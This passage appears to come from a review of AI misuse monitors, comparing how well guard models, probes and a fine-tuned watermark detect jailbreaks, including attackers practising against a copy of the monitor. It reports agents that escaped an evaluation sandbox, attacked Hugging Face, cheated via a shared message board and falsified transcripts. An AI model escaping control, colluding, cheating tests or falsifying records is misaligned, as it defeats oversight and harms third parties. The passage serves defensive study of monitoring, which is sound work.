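| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreak templates | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
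| Nested fictional stories | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translated requests | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| The same search, practising on a copy of the monitor | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

The last row shows the main result. Practice made the ordinary probe much easier to evade, but the watermark still caught 63% of the harmful answers on average, ranging from 41% to 76% depending on the pair of keys. Practising on four keys at once didn't help evade the watermark either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts got past all four detectors, and 6 of those 16 got past a fifth.

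The watermark's advantage is smaller than the last row suggests. Attackers who ignored it evaded it 68% of the time, while those who practised against it succeeded only 37% of the time. An unknown key explains why practice might not help, but not why it would make attackers less successful, so the two sets of prompts probably differ in some other way. A real attacker would also choose whichever attack works best, so each method should be judged by its worst row. By that measure, the watermark misses 68% of harmful answers, compared with 88% for Qwen3Guard, 90% for Llama Guard and 93% for the probe. This is the best result of the four, but still far too weak for a security boundary. The watermark's AUROC on the automated search was 0.90, another case where a method ranks answers well but detects harmful ones poorly when few false alarms are allowed.

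The secret also has to stay hidden in practice. Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker never learns the detector's verdicts, which fits a monitor that silently records misuse for later review. A monitor that cuts off an answer, as Anthropic's does, lets the attacker see which prompts failed. Aremu and colleagues didn't test against an attacker with this information.

Unlike a probe, watermarking changes the model through fine-tuning. This took about four hours on one graphics card and lowered scores on six of seven standard tests, with the largest losses on programming problems (2.2 percentage points) and school mathematics (1.7). Since the key is built into the weights, an operator whose key leaks has to fine-tune the model again. Any other probes on the model would also need checking, because fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. Once the model is fine-tuned, running the detector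 takes almost no compute.

The recipe worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo with the same settings, though each model needed its own fine-tuning. AUROC on ordinary harmful answers was within two points of the Qwen results.

A company can also give each policy its own direction, so that an alarm shows which policy triggered it. Aremu and colleagues tested this with 20 invented people, each with a secret that the model had memorised. When the model revealed a secret, the detector identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Policies on phishing and romance scams may be harder to tell apart than memorised secrets about different people.

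Watermarking avoids part of the soundness problem, because the operator creates the signal instead of relying on one already in the model. But the model learns what counts as harmful from labels, and some of those labels came from a text monitor that marked where the harm begins in each answer. The watermark can therefore miss the same harmful text that the monitor missed.

### Customers who can't look inside

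Only whoever runs the model can use these defences. Kim and Kang (2026) note in *AlienLM* that customers increasingly access models through text-only interfaces. Such customers can't even check whether the provider's probe works.

As a partial solution, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and monitoring that model's activations. This can work for judging whether an email is a scam, but is much less promising for predicting what the closed model is about to do. It also gives up a probe's main compute saving, since it requires running a second model.

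Open weights don't always make a model's activations accessible in practice. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few organisations have the hardware to run it, let alone study it.

### The monitor that wasn't running

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and broke into systems at Hugging Face. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

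*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board to cheat on their test, and about 700 joined the attack to get the answers. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

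The isolation failed because of a software flaw. OpenAI has a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and might have caught the failure, but it wasn't running on these tests. Henry quotes the company's conclusion that the version now in use would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, using a system that may have improved since July.

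Coverage is therefore the first of six claims that *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes independent evaluators should test inside AI companies. A developer should be able to show that its monitors run everywhere it uses its models internally. AISI reached a similar conclusion after agents in one of its tests took action against real people. Before resuming most of its tests, it made changes that combined tighter limits on internet access with real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026).

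Covering every model is harder with activation monitors than with text monitors, because each new research model needs its own probe and research models change often. A company's newest and most capable model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, is the most likely to have no probe or an outdated one.

The incident doesn't show whether activation monitoring would have worked. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days. Henry reports that they relied on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR's report never mentions activations. Agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

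OpenAI told METR that the research model was no longer available, even to its own researchers, so investigators couldn't have recomputed the activations from the transcripts afterwards. Even with the model, recomputing would give the wrong activations for any passage an agent had falsified. A monitor that records its alarms live, in a place the agents can't reach, avoids both problems. OpenAI now tests its internal monitoring system, which includes probes, on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

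### What stored activations can reveal

Keeping the activations themselves would help investigators, but it takes a lot of space. For Mistral-7B, the residual stream takes up about 262 kilobytes per token, so storing it for a 1,000-token answer would require 262 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text.

Stored activations can also expose what users wrote. Jakkli and colleagues found that activation oracles often succeed by working out the words near an activation, and natural language autoencoders can usually describe its general theme. Neither result measures how much of a private conversation someone could recover from a stolen file of activations, but both are good reasons to protect such files as carefully as the conversations themselves.

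A log of activation events is far smaller but can still be sensitive. GAVEL's elements include "LGBTQ+", "ethnoracial identity" and "electoral politics". If an operator stored every event under a user's name, the log would record who had discussed these subjects, including people who had broken no rule. European data protection law specially protects information about sexual orientation, ethnic origin and political opinions. An operator could keep only the events that triggered a rule and discard the rest when the conversation ends.

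Aremu and colleagues warn that a hidden detector could enforce policies that users would contest if they knew about them, and could amount to surveillance without clear disclosure. A company can tell users which behaviour it monitors and how long it keeps the records without revealing the secret key, because the watermark's security doesn't depend on hiding the method.
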